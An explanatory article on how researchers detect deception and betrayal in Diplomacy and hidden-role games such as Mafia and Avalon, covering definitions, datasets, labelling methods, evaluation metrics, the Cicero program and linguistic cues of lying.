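# Detecting deception in Diplomacy and other strategy games played through conversation

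## What counts as deception in these games?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, designed by Allan B. Calhamer in 1954. It has no dice, and players spend much of their time talking. They form alliances, promise one another help and often break their word. Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon are party games in which some players hide which side they are on. Deceiving other players is a normal way to win all of these games, so researchers in computational linguistics and artificial intelligence use them to study deception. They build programs that try to detect it from the wording of messages, the moves on the board, or both. Games suit this research because the record shows both what players said and what they then did. Players are also fairly open about their lies. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) contrasts players with lawyers in depositions and people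 on dating sites, who will not willingly admit to lying.

### One turn of Diplomacy

Each player runs one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 scoring territories, called supply centres. A player may keep one army or fleet for each centre they control, and wins outright by controlling 18. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the only element of chance is the draw for countries at the start. All units have the same strength, and only one can occupy a province at a time.

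Players need each other because all units are equally strong. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) describes a situation in which England has an army in Belgium and wants the Ruhr, where a German army stands. If England attacks alone, the strength is one against one and the attack fails. If France orders its army in Burgundy, which borders the Ruhr, to support the English move, the attack has a strength of two and the German army must retreat. England could use a second army of its own for this, but most countries start with only three units, and a unit that gives support cannot move that turn.

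England has to ask France to support its attack. Players can talk privately in twos and threes before each turn, for half an hour before the first and fifteen minutes before each later one. France may agree to England's proposal, but Germany may also be making France an offer. The talk has to be specific because a support order counts only if it names the exact move the other unit makes. This matters for detection because players make many promises that can later be compared with their orders.

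An order tells one unit to move, hold, support or convoy (carry an army across water). When the talking stops, all players write their orders in secret and then reveal them at the same moment. France may have ordered its army in Burgundy to give the support, to stay where it is, or to move into Belgium with support from a second French army in Picardy. In the last case, the English army fails to take the Ruhr and loses Belgium as well. England learns what France chose only when the orders are revealed, too late to change its own.

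The rules give England no remedy, because players may say anything they wish and neither conversations nor written agreements bind them. Renegade Game Studios accepts lying as part of the game in its quick-start guide, but warns that a player who lies consistently will run out of willing allies. Consistent with this advice, players in the data do lie, but most of what they write is true.

### Hidden-role games

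In Mafia and Werewolf, which are much the same game with different stories, a few players secretly form a team. They know one another, but the majority doesn't know who they are. Each night the team kills a player, who leaves the game, and each day all the remaining players argue about who is on the team and vote someone out. Avalon replaces the killings with missions, which traitors can sabotage if the other players let them take part. The loyal side also has something to hide, because one loyal player, Merlin, knows who the traitors are, and the traitors can still win at the end by identifying Merlin.

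In hidden-role games, deception conceals an identity. A player's role normally stays the same throughout the game, so a detector has one fact to guess about each player and can draw on the whole game's conversation to guess it. In Diplomacy, everyone can see which country each player controls, and all players have the same objective, so deception usually conceals a plan. Plans change, sometimes after a player has sent a message about them, and the same player can be honest with England and dishonest with Germany within five minutes. A detector for Diplomacy therefore has to judge single messages or offers, and labeling a player a "liar" is of little use.

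### Lie, broken commitment, deception, betrayal

Everyday speech uses these words loosely, and the research literature is not much stricter. The differences decide what a detector can hope to find.

A *lie* is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive the listener. Peskov and colleagues gave players nearly this definition when asking them to label their own messages. A player who passes on a false rumour about Turkey in good faith has not lied. *Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers now dispute whether lying requires an intention to deceive. The requirement is worth keeping for game chat because players make jokes and sarcastic remarks that are false but not meant to be believed.

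A *broken commitment* is an action that a player promised in a message and did not order. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, give it a formula. Let a be the action that player i promises player j, and let A be the set of orders that player i finally submits. Then:

BC(a, A) = 1 if a is not in A, and 0 otherwise.

Saying yes to someone else's proposal counts as a promise. The formula does not depend on what the player was thinking or how the turn came out. For example, if France orders the support it promised England, but a German attack from Munich on Burgundy cancels that support and England's move fails, France has still kept its word. Computer programs can also break commitments to each other. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) had programs agree on contracts about joint plans.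 They found that programs that broke their contracts gained an advantage over the others, but this advantage shrank sharply when the others punished them.

*Deception* is the broadest of the terms and covers any deliberate attempt to give another player a false belief, whether by false words, true words, silence or moves. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie requires a statement, so nobody can lie by omission. A player can still deceive by omission. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, reserves the word "deception" for true but misleading statements, actions that convey a false impression, and the deliberate withholding of information. He treats lies separately, whereas researchers on Diplomacy mostly count them as a form of deception. According to Wongkamjan and colleagues,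 some top players deceive without ever saying anything outright untrue.

A *betrayal* is a hostile act that ends an established, reciprocal alliance. Niculae and colleagues identify betrayals from the players' orders alone. Two players count as friends if they have exchanged at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support over at least three seasons (turns), with no more than five seasons between acts. The friendship ends in betrayal if at least two hostile acts follow, such as invading the other's territory or supporting the other's enemy, and the betrayer is whoever commits the first. Moves by two allies into the same empty province do not count as hostile, since allies sometimes do this on purpose to keep the province empty.

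The following cases separate the four terms.

| Case | Lie | Broken commitment | Deception | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then notices a French threat and moves to Denmark without telling England | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Russia tells Turkey, truthfully, that Austria wants help against Turkey, and leaves out that Russia has agreed to give it | No | No | Yes | No |
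| Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, and orders it to hold | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany invents a past as a Boy Scout in Maine to win Austria's trust | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| After years of mutual support Italy attacks Austria, having promised nothing for that turn | No | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Austria thanks its old ally Germany for a joint plan, promises to follow it, and invades Germany | Almost certainly | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |

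People disagree about the Danish case. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who supplied the example, count it as deception even though Germany may have meant no harm, because England still holds a false belief and may waste a unit on supporting a move that never happens. This is a practical choice for a program that cannot detect motives, but it would also count mistakes as deception, since under the official rules a legal order stands even if the player wrote it by mistake. It seems better to call the Danish move a broken commitment and leave open whether it was deception. Germany was withholding in Ellin's sense if it had time to warn England and chose to keep quiet, but not if the clock ran out. A player who writes afterwards that they typed the order wrong may also be lying to cover a commitment that they broke on purpose.

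In an example from the official rulebook, Russia promises to move its army out of Prussia but leaves it there. Germany, relying on the promise, orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin, and the Russian army blocks both moves. Nobody attacks Germany, so a detector that looked only for attacks would miss the lie. Comparing messages with orders would not expose the Boy Scout story, which Peskov and colleagues found in one of their games, because no order could contradict it. In another of their games, Italy told each of its four remaining rivals that it accepted a shared draw, then kept fighting.

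Austria answered the German proposal with "Sounds like a perfect plan!" and invaded immediately afterwards. Niculae and colleagues interpret the friendliness as concealment, which is surely right. But only Austria could say whether it already planned to invade when it replied, because the orders would be the same if it had changed its mind ten minutes later.

### Cicero

Much of the later research uses Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe two main parts: a strategy engine, which chooses the moves, and a language model, which writes messages to fit the moves that the engine has chosen. They entered it in 40 games of an online league, where it averaged a score of 25.8% against 12.4% for its human opponents. Two components of the engine matter for detecting deception.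 A *policy* gives the probability of each set of orders that a player might submit: say, 70% that France supports England, 20% that it holds and 10% that it attacks Belgium. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how well a player will do from a position if given orders are played. Meta trained it on games that the program played against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from the way people play. To predict what another player will do, Cicero computes the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

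U = u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ)

Here u(π) is the value that the player can expect from policy π, τ is the policy that imitation of human games would predict given the conversation so far, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. A French promise of support shifts τ towards support, but if France would do much better by taking Belgium, u shifts the prediction back towards that move. Cicero therefore discounts a promise to the extent that the speaker would gain by breaking it, without ever labelling a message true or false.

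### How to score a detector

Lies are rare in Diplomacy. In Peskov and colleagues' training data, players marked 591 of 13,132 messages as lies, or 4.5%. This share is called the *base rate*, and when it is low, ordinary accuracy is a nearly useless measure of a detector.

Take 1,000 messages of which 50 are lies. A program that answers "true" every time is right 950 times, an accuracy of 95%, and catches no lies at all. Now take a detector that flags 40 messages, of which 20 really are lies. It misses 30 lies and wrongly accuses 20 honest messages, so it too is right 950 times. Accuracy cannot tell the two apart, and other measures can:

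- *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that really are lies: 20 of 40, or 0.50.
- *Recall* is the share of all lies that the detector flags: 20 of 50, or 0.40.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.44.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies and the share of truths classified correctly. The detector gets 40% of the lies and 930 of the 950 truths (97.9%), which averages to 0.69. Chance is 0.5.

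| Method | Flagged | Lies caught | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | 0 | 0 | 95% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always "lie" | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| The detector | 40 | 20 | 95% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The middle row shows why F1 uses a harmonic mean. A program that accuses everybody would get a respectable 0.53 from an ordinary average of 0.05 and 1.00, but the harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. Papers also differ in which F1 they report. Some average the F1 for lies with the F1 for truths, and since truths are easy to get right, the detector above would then score 0.71.

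Even careful researchers can confuse these measures. Peskov and colleagues write that humans spot 93.9% of lies, but that figure is most likely accuracy over all messages, true ones included. They also report that human players have an F1 on lies of only 22.5 out of 100. Players in the training games voiced 566 suspicions against 591 actual lies, so to catch 93.9% of the lies they would have had to be right nearly every time, and their F1 would be well above 90.

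Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the detector stays the same. Suppose the detector above is run on 1,000 messages, only 10 of which are lies. If it still catches 40% of lies and wrongly flags about 2% of truths, it will catch 4 lies and flag about 21 honest messages. Its precision drops from 0.50 to about 0.16, while its recall and balanced accuracy stay the same. Precision measured in games where people lie often is therefore a poor guide to precision in games where they seldom do.

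Which error is worse depends on what the detector is for. Low recall leaves a player exposed to unflagged lies, while low precision leads them to distrust honest allies, whom they need in order to win. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) presents CTRL-D, a detector that combines the text of a message with Cicero's estimates of who gains and loses from the offer. The paper argues that CTRL-D's low recall and high precision can suit a tool for friction, meaning a deliberate interruption that makes a person examine a decision before acting.

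## How do researchers know which messages were lies?

To score a detector, researchers need to know which messages were lies, but only the sender knows that for certain. Researchers have used five kinds of evidence.

| Source of the label | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The sender, when sending | What the speaker meant at that moment | Which part of a long message was false; lies the speaker won't admit |
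| The receiver, on reading | Whether the receiver was suspicious | Whether the suspicion was right |
| Later moves | Whether the player did what they promised | Lies about anything except orders; honest changes of mind |
| The speaker's secret role | Which side the speaker was on | True statements by deceivers; lies by loyal players |
| Outside reviewers | What a careful reader finds deceptive afterwards | What the speaker believed |

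These labels can disagree about a single message. Suppose France sincerely promises to support England, England doesn't believe it, and France then changes its mind. France's own label is "true", England's is "lie", and the orders show a broken commitment. None of the labels is a mistake, but detectors trained on different labels will learn different things.

### Asking the players

Peskov and colleagues asked players to label each message they sent as truthful or meant to deceive. They collected 17,289 messages from 12 games of Diplomacy, which people played on the website Backstabbr while talking on Discord. Players had to send their messages through a bot, which held each one until the sender had labelled it. The receiver then said whether they thought it was a lie. The bot also copied the state of the board from Backstabbr, so the researchers could match each message to the position at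 the time.

The researchers told players that people who lie typically say what they "know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener". This definition comes from the philosopher Frederick Siegler, and experienced players helped the researchers find one that suited Diplomacy. People generally prefer to admit to degrees of deception, but players had to label every message, so the researchers kept the task simple by offering only "truth" and "lie". They asked players to label a long message as a lie if it mixed truth and lies. They also counted strategic omissions as deception, which fits badly with Siegler's definition, so two players could reasonably have labelled the same evasive message differently.

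The players came from Diplomacy forums, tournaments and board game clubs. Some were beginners, but the average player had played more than fifty games and thought they were better than average at lying. About 80% were male, and 95% spoke English as their first language.

A game could last a month, and people already play Diplomacy for free, so the researchers designed the payments to keep players in the game without changing how they lied. Players received at least $40 for finishing. The winner got $24, which players shared if they agreed to a draw. Another $10 went to the player who sent the most messages that they marked as lies and the receiver believed. Peskov (2022) adds in his doctoral thesis, *Gathering Language Data Using Experts*, that players got $10 for starting and that nobody dropped out. The researchers kept the bonus for lying small so that nobody would be tempted to mark everything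 as a lie. They also monitored the games during play and found no player who marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies.

Senders marked close to 5% of messages as lies, and receivers suspected about as many, but often not the same ones. The share of lies varied from game to game. In one game, where a skilled liar playing Italy came to dominate, senders marked 8% of messages as lies, while receivers suspected only 3% and were rarely right.

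In a sample conversation on the dataset's web page, *Diplomacy* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), Russia proposes an alliance to Turkey and agrees to keep both their fleets out of the Black Sea. Russia marked both messages as lies, and Turkey believed them. Later, Turkey asks Russia to withdraw its fleet from the Black Sea, and Russia apologises the following season for having missed the message. Russia marked this apology as true, though it looks like another lie. Without that label, the researchers could not have told from Russia's orders whether this was a real oversight or an excuse.

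### How often players spotted a lie

The two labels together give four outcomes. Peskov and colleagues named one after Cassandra, who in Greek myth told the truth and was never believed. The examples in this table are theirs, and the counts are for the two games they set aside for testing.

| Outcome | Sender's label | Receiver's label | Example | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Truth | Truth | A player says hello and suggests that the two might cooperate | about 2,144 |
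| Deceived | Lie | Truth | A player thanks the receiver for being a terrific ally | 165 |
| Caught | Lie | Lie | A player claims to have sincerely wanted a deal last turn, but to have taken silence as a bad sign | 42 |
| Cassandra | Truth | Lie | A player promises to write to nobody else until the two have a plan | about 124 |

Peskov and colleagues give the counts for lies directly. The counts for true messages follow from the score they report for human players, an F1 of 22.5 out of 100 on lies. Players caught 42 of 207 lies, so their recall R was 0.203. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives their precision:

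P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.225 × 0.203 / (0.406 − 0.225) ≈ 0.25

Players therefore flagged about 166 messages as lies, but about 124 of these, or three in four, were honest. They also missed four out of five lies.

This calculation also explains the claim that humans spot 93.9% of lies, which appears in Peskov and colleagues' own copy of the paper. The figure is 88.3% in both the published version and the thesis. Players judged about 2,186 of the 2,475 test messages correctly, counting true ones, which is 88.3%, so the published figure is accuracy over all messages rather than the share of lies spotted. The older figure can't be accuracy on the same messages, because players missed 165 lies, and those errors alone would limit accuracy to 93.3%. It may come from a different set of messages, or it may be an error that the researchers corrected.

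Players did somewhat better than chance. Random guessing scores an F1 of 14.9 on the same test. About 8.4% of the test messages were lies, and a message that a player suspected was about three times as likely to be a lie as one picked at random. Players correctly judged about 95% of truths but only 20% of lies, which works out to a balanced accuracy of 0.57, where chance is 0.5. Psychologists call this pattern the *veracity effect*. It occurs because people tend to assume that what they hear is true.

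The lies that players caught were often ones they could check with another player. One player told another not to believe Turkey, claiming to have "said nothing of the sort". The receiver could ask Turkey about this, and correctly marked the message as a lie. Players tended to miss lies that took the form of promises of long-term alliances, long apologies, or claims that another country was spreading false information. The human baseline therefore measures more than skill at reading messages, since players could also use their other conversations and the board.

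Receivers' labels may also underestimate what players suspected. The researchers paid a bonus for successful lies but none for spotting them, so receivers had little reason to label carefully. The conversation between Germany and the successful Italy, which Peskov and colleagues published at length, gives reason to doubt the labels. Late in the game, Italy gave its word that it did not know England's plans and had not asked. Germany correctly marked this as a lie. Italy then sent more denials and complaints, marking them all as lies. Germany marked them as true, even though its replies accused Italy of dishonesty. Germany later told Italy that England had been forwarding Italy's messages, "so I knew you were giving England my moves." Germany's labels may have been sincere if it found this out later, but if it already knew when the denials arrived, they did not reflect what it believed.

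### What labelling may change

Having to label every message could change how people play. A player who has to click "lie" might be evasive instead, or might lie more freely because lying has become part of the study and could earn $10. Receivers may become more suspicious when a bot asks them about each message. These effects could offset each other, and it's hard to say how large they are because all 12 games used the bot. According to Peskov, the researchers took the precaution of not telling players during data collection which words they had found to be associated with lies.

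The players were aware of the labels and sometimes joked with them. When Germany excused its silence by saying it had been away brewing lager, Italy replied that it would take the joke literally and give it a thumbs down, although it didn't think Germany had meant to deceive. In the published transcript, the joke is labelled "truth" and the suspicion is attached to Germany's next message, which suggested that they attack Austria. Italy may have distrusted that suggestion too, or the label may have ended up on the wrong message. Later Italy told Germany, "You are my favorite," and marked it as true. Germany marked it as a lie, explaining that Italy's favourite was clearly Austria. The data counts this as a Cassandra, an honest message that the receiver disbelieved, but it was banter. Such jokes are probably rare, but receivers didn't suspect many messages either, so a handful of jokes could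 matter.

A more serious problem is that senders may label the plan behind a message instead of what the message says. For most of the game, Italy marked nearly everything it wrote to Germany as true. Once it was working against Germany, it marked long runs of messages as lies, including a correct explanation of how to order a convoy and a message saying it had to leave and would be back in a few hours. The convoy advice may have been part of a trap, in which case the label fairly records Italy's intent, but a detector reading the message will find nothing false in it. Italy also won the bonus for the most successful lies in this game, so it had a small reason to mark doubtful cases as lies, though there is no evidence that the money affected its labels.

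Even so, the sender's label is the best available evidence of what a player meant at the time. It can distinguish a lie from a sincere promise that the player later broke, which no other source in the first table can do reliably. Peskov and colleagues also asked players after each game whom they had betrayed and who had betrayed them, but by then the players knew how the game had turned out.

### Labels from moves

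Researchers who use players' moves to identify lies don't have to recruit anyone or interrupt a game. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016) extracted friendships from existing Diplomacy logs, according to the notes to their dataset. The players in those games wrote without a bot asking whether each message was a lie, so their wording should be closer to that of ordinary play.

Researchers who infer lies from players' moves can only guess at intentions, as with Austria's cheerful reply to Germany in the example from Niculae and colleagues. They also can't use moves to identify lies about subjects other than moves, such as what a player has heard from Turkey or why they were slow to reply.

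### Labels from secret roles

In hidden-role games, researchers can label messages easily because they know after the game who was on which side. Some label everything a Mafia member wrote as deceptive and everything else as true. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) did this with a published set of Mafia games that had no labels for individual messages, to get training data for programs that would judge single messages in Avalon. UNIDECOR, a merged collection of deception datasets, had already labeled another set of Mafia games this way.

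Labeling messages by the sender's role makes some sense, because Mafia members want to hide who they are for the whole game, and even their small talk may help them do so. If the aim is to work out who is in the Mafia, the role is the right label, and nobody can dispute it.

But labeling statements by the speaker's role misidentifies which ones were lies. A Mafia member who reminds the others who was killed last night, agrees that it is time to vote, or points out a real contradiction in someone's story is telling the truth, yet these statements are labeled as lies. Mafia members have to say many true things to pass as ordinary players. An ordinary player who bluffs to see how others react gets the label "true". A program trained on these labels will learn how Mafia members talk, which may depend more on how much they say or whom they accuse than on whether a given statement is false. Peskov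 and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier datasets from games with fixed roles, in which a person either always lies or always tells the truth.

### Labels from outside reviewers

Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues collected 20 games of Avalon with 30 different players for *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023). Each game had four good players and two evil ones, who took turns writing in a chat window with a time limit. The researchers labelled all 2,384 messages by hand, marking the persuasion strategy in each player's messages and the kind of deception in evil players' messages. They also recorded what players believed about one another's roles as the game went on. These beliefs are similar to the suspicions in the Diplomacy data, but they concern people rather than single messages.

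Clay and colleagues later reduced the deception labels to two categories, "true" and "deceptive", and found that 18% of the messages were deceptive. Evil players made up a third of each group, so if everyone wrote about equally often, labelling all of the evil players' messages as deceptive would have marked about 33% of messages. Almost half of those labels would have been wrong by the reviewers' standard. Clay and colleagues trained several of their programs on role labels from Mafia and tested them on the reviewers' labels from Avalon, so a poor result could come from the mismatch between the labels as well as from the programs.

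Reviewers' labels can also be wrong because reviewers have to infer what a player believed, even though they can read the whole conversation and take their time. Clay and colleagues report that they struggled to label the messages accurately. Peskov and colleagues argued that third parties could not reliably tell what a sender intended, so they had players label their own messages.

The Avalon labels also leave out deception by good players, because Stepputtis and colleagues labelled deception only for the evil side. Good players have reasons to lie too, which is partly why Clay and colleagues chose the game. Merlin, for example, might pretend to trust a player he knows is evil. His message would count as true, and if a detector correctly flagged it as deceptive, that would be scored as a false alarm.

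## Does wording reveal a coming betrayal?

Players who are going to betray an ally write slightly differently beforehand, but the difference is too small for the ally to rely on. The main evidence comes from Niculae and colleagues, who studied messages that allies exchanged while they were still helping each other. They used a program to predict which alliances would end in betrayal. Its predictions were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance.

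### How the study worked

The researchers took their games from two websites where people play Diplomacy. They dropped unfinished and non-standard games, along with messages to and from the games' administrators, which left 249 games and about 145,000 messages. A season lasted nine days on average, so players had time to write at length. More than half of the messages with at least one full sentence had five or more.

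The researchers identified alliances and betrayals from support orders and attacks, using the definitions given earlier. Nobody had to read a message to decide which alliances had ended in betrayal, so the wording could not influence the labels.

Comparing all broken alliances with all unbroken ones would have been misleading, because older alliances were less likely to end. The chance of ending was 35% for an alliance two seasons old and 23% for one that had lasted ten seasons or more. Old allies may also write differently just because they know each other well. The researchers therefore matched each alliance that ended in betrayal with the most similar one that didn't, based on how long the alliance had lasted and how far the game had progressed. After matching, the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

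The study also used only messages from before the last friendly act. If Austria last supports Germany in spring 1904 and invades in the autumn, the study ignores everything the two wrote after the spring orders. The remaining messages date from when Germany was still cooperating and had presumably not noticed anything wrong. Including a summer quarrel would have made the coming betrayal obvious. But this rule also removes the messages in which a betrayer is most likely to lie outright, such as Austria's "Sounds like a perfect plan!", sent just before it invaded.

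### What the betrayers did differently

The researchers expected a stable alliance to be balanced, so they looked for differences between the two allies. They measured 16 features of each player's messages automatically. One program estimated the share of sentences with a positive tone, and another rated politeness. They measured planning by counting words that refer to the future, such as "next" and "thereafter".

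| Feature | Finding in alliances that ended in betrayal | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | One ally wrote more than the other | below 0.001 |
| Positive tone | The betrayer was more positive than the victim | 0.008 |
| Positive tone | The betrayer was more positive than a player in a matched lasting alliance | 0.001 |
| Planning words | The betrayer used fewer than the victim | 0.03 |
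| Politeness | The betrayer was slightly more polite than the victim | 0.09 |
| Subjectivity (opinion, suspicion, accusation) | No significant difference | not reported |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05, so the evidence on politeness is weak. Testing 16 features also makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p-value by chance. A strict correction for this would lower the threshold to about 0.003 (0.05 divided by 16). The results for the number of messages and for the comparison of betrayers with players in lasting alliances would still meet that threshold, but the result for planning would not.

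Niculae and colleagues speculate that betrayers are overly positive to compensate for the coming betrayal, and that they plan less because they know the cooperation won't last. This is plausible, but the position on the board could also explain it. When two allies have defeated their common enemies, they have less to plan together and more to gain by attacking each other, even if neither has decided to attack yet. The researchers matched alliances by age and stage of the game, but not by where the armies stood. They conclude that the intention to betray can leak through language, but the orders can't show whether a player already had that intention when writing.

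The eventual betrayer was slightly more polite over the alliance as a whole. As the break approached, however, the betrayer became less polite and the victim became more polite. These changes partly cancel out in an average, which helps explain the weak p-value. The researchers suggest that a betrayer may use politeness as part of the deception, or that a player who keeps receiving rude requests may come to value the alliance less. Players who wrote more sentences per message were more likely to betray their ally eventually, but less likely to do so right away.

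Some of the late signs were in the victim's own messages. Players who began to make more plans and requests were at greater risk of imminent betrayal. The researchers think this may be because plans and requests put pressure on an alliance. Victims could in principle notice this change in their own writing, but planning less would make it harder to coordinate moves, which players need to do.

### How well the cues predict betrayal

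The researchers first tested whether they could predict that an alliance would end in betrayal at all. They treated each season of an alliance as a separate case, with 663 seasons from alliances that ended in betrayal and 712 from alliances that lasted. They used logistic regression, a simple model that weights each feature and adds up the results. They never split seasons from the same game between the training data and the data used to check the model.

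The model was right 57% of the time. Always answering "lasting" would have been right 52% of the time (712 of 1,375 cases). The model's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for uninformative guesses and 1 for perfect ones, was 0.14. The improvement over chance was statistically significant but may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the model's settings by how well they performed on the same games used for the final score.

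The model ended up using only features of the potential betrayer's messages. A positive tone and more sentences per message pointed to betrayal. Planning words, a negative tone, longer sentences and words that connect ideas, such as "because" or "whereas", pointed to a lasting alliance.

In the second test, the researchers tried to predict when a betrayal would come. They took alliances of at least four seasons that ended in betrayal and trained a model to pick out the season just before the last friendly act. Only 14% of the seasons fitted that description. The best model had an F1 of 0.31 and a Matthews correlation of 0.17, again significantly better than chance.

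This F1 is less impressive than it looks. A program that gave a warning every season would have a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be:

2 × 0.14 × 1 / (0.14 + 1) ≈ 0.25

Judging from the model's two scores and the 14% share, only about one warning in four or five came in the right season. The researchers note that 39% of the false alarms came within two seasons of the last friendly act, so some warnings may have been early rather than wrong. But these alliances lasted about seven seasons on average, so even with random timing, many false alarms would have fallen close to the end.

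### Did the program beat the victims?

Niculae and colleagues say that their program could anticipate betrayal better than the human players. This is true of their data only because of how they built it. They counted a betrayal only if the victim was still cooperating shortly before it, and they treated that cooperation as proof that the victim suspected nothing. Every victim in the data therefore failed to see the betrayal coming, which the researchers acknowledge puts the human players at chance level by construction.

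Players who saw a betrayal coming are either missing from the study's data or appear in another role. Suppose Germany realises that Austria is about to invade. If Germany attacks first, the researchers record Germany as the betrayer. If Germany moves its armies to the border and Austria gives up the plan, no betrayal takes place, and the researchers might even use the alliance as an example of a lasting one.

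Continuing to support an ally doesn't prove that a player trusts them. Germany may suspect Austria and still support it because Russia is a greater danger. To compare people with the program fairly, researchers would have to ask players throughout the game whether they expected each of their alliances to last, and include the alliances that did. Peskov and colleagues came closer by asking the receiver of each message whether they thought it was a lie. Their best program detected lies about as well as the players did.

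### From betrayals to single lies

Peskov and colleagues trained several models on messages that players had labelled as truthful or deceptive when sending them. They used nine games for training, one for choosing settings and two for testing. Because lies were rare, they penalised the models more heavily for misclassifying lies than truths.

The simplest models used logistic regression on eight word lists, called "Harbingers" after the 2015 study. The lists cover claims, subjectivity, premises, contingency, comparison, expansion, references to the future, and references to other times. Another model, known as a *bag of words* because it ignores word order, gave a weight to every word in the messages.

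The researchers then tried a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes words in order and stores information about earlier ones. One version also took the earlier messages in the conversation as input. The researchers also gave some models a feature called *power*, the sender's supply centres minus the receiver's. If Italy has seven centres and Germany has two, a message from Italy to Germany has a power of +5.

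The exact scores differ between the two versions of the paper, but they support the same conclusions about the main additions.

| Addition | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| All words instead of the word lists | A better average over truths and lies, but a worse score on lies alone |
| Power, added to the word lists | Almost nothing |
| Earlier messages and power, added to the LSTM | A better score than the LSTM alone, and the best model overall |
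| Power, added to the LSTM that already read earlier messages | A clear improvement on lies |
| BERT, a language model already trained on other text | No notable improvement, probably because there were too few messages to adapt it |

Power is a single number taken from the board, so part of the best model's success did not come from wording. The researchers included it because a stronger player might feel freer to lie to a weaker neighbour. It improved the predictions of the model that used the conversation but not those based on word lists, perhaps because the same words mean different things from a strong player and a weak one. For example, a promise of help from a player with seven centres may deserve more suspicion than the same promise from a player with two.

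Earlier messages helped in some cases where a lie could not be detected from a single message. In one example, France told Austria that it was worried about Russia and Turkey advancing together. Austria believed this, and the model given only that message classified it as truthful. The model with context identified the lie because its input included an earlier question about whether Austria and Turkey were cooperating.

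The best model still missed most lies. Of the 207 lies in the test games, it caught 38, while the players caught 42.

| | Model caught the lie | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Player caught the lie | 10 | 32 |
| Player missed it | 28 | 137 |

The model and the players mostly caught different lies. They both caught ten lies, close to the roughly eight expected if their successes were unrelated. Together they caught 70, or 34%, compared with 20% for the players alone. The model is therefore more useful as a second opinion than its recall alone suggests, but a player who also distrusted every message it flagged would add its false alarms to their own.

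The model was better than players at detecting lies that relied on vague excuses and grand promises. In one such lie, a player apologised for an earlier attack and proposed working together to stop France so that they could all share a draw. The receiver believed it, but the model flagged it as a lie. Both could catch more specific lies, such as a possible offer to support a move to Munich. Half of the lies that both caught contained the word "support", but there were only ten lies in this group.

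### Which words went with lies

In the bag-of-words model, words that express sincerity, such as "sincerely" and "frankly", predicted lies, as did words that Peskov and colleagues associate with apologies. Casual forms of address such as "dude" predicted truth, as did question words and words about time, such as "weekend" and "morning". Words from the subjectivity and premise lists predicted lies, while words from the expansion list predicted truth.

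Some of these words probably reflect what is happening in the game more than how liars write. Budapest and Sevastopol were associated with lies, and Berlin with truth. The researchers explain that players fight over Budapest and Sevastopol more often, while Berlin is more secure. A player who mentions Sevastopol is therefore talking about a place that players often have reason to lie about.

Other words may reflect the habits of particular people. The training games contained few lies, and some players took part in more than one game. If a player who says "dude" a lot is also unusually honest, a model can learn to associate the word with honesty, which improves its score when the same player appears in a test game. Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, recommend keeping all of a person's statements in either the training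 set or the test set. Their archive includes identifiers for this purpose. It contains 41 datasets in a common format, including the Diplomacy messages and two collections of Mafia games.

The word lists also overlap, so they do not provide fully independent evidence. Seven of the 14 entries on the list for the future, including "next", "then" and "later", are also on the list for expansion. A message such as "Next year you take Rome, then I take Tunis" would count towards both. When betrayers use fewer words from both lists, or honest messages contain more from one, the same few words may be responsible.

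### Do the same cues appear elsewhere?

Psychologists have several theories about why lies should sound different. One is that lying takes more mental effort, so liars use simpler language. Another is that liars distance themselves from what they say, for instance by using "I" less. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reviews these theories and lists the patterns researchers expect to find. The Diplomacy results only partly match that list.

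| Feature | Usual expectation for lies | Before a betrayal (Niculae and colleagues) | In labelled lies (Peskov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | Less | More | Not among the reported cues |
| Length | Fewer and shorter sentences | More sentences, with fewer words in each | Not among the reported cues |
| Words that connect ideas | Fewer words of contrast | Fewer | Fewer expansion words, more premises |
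| Subjective language | More vague and hedging expressions | No significant difference | More |
| Words about time | Fewer | Fewer planning words | Fewer |

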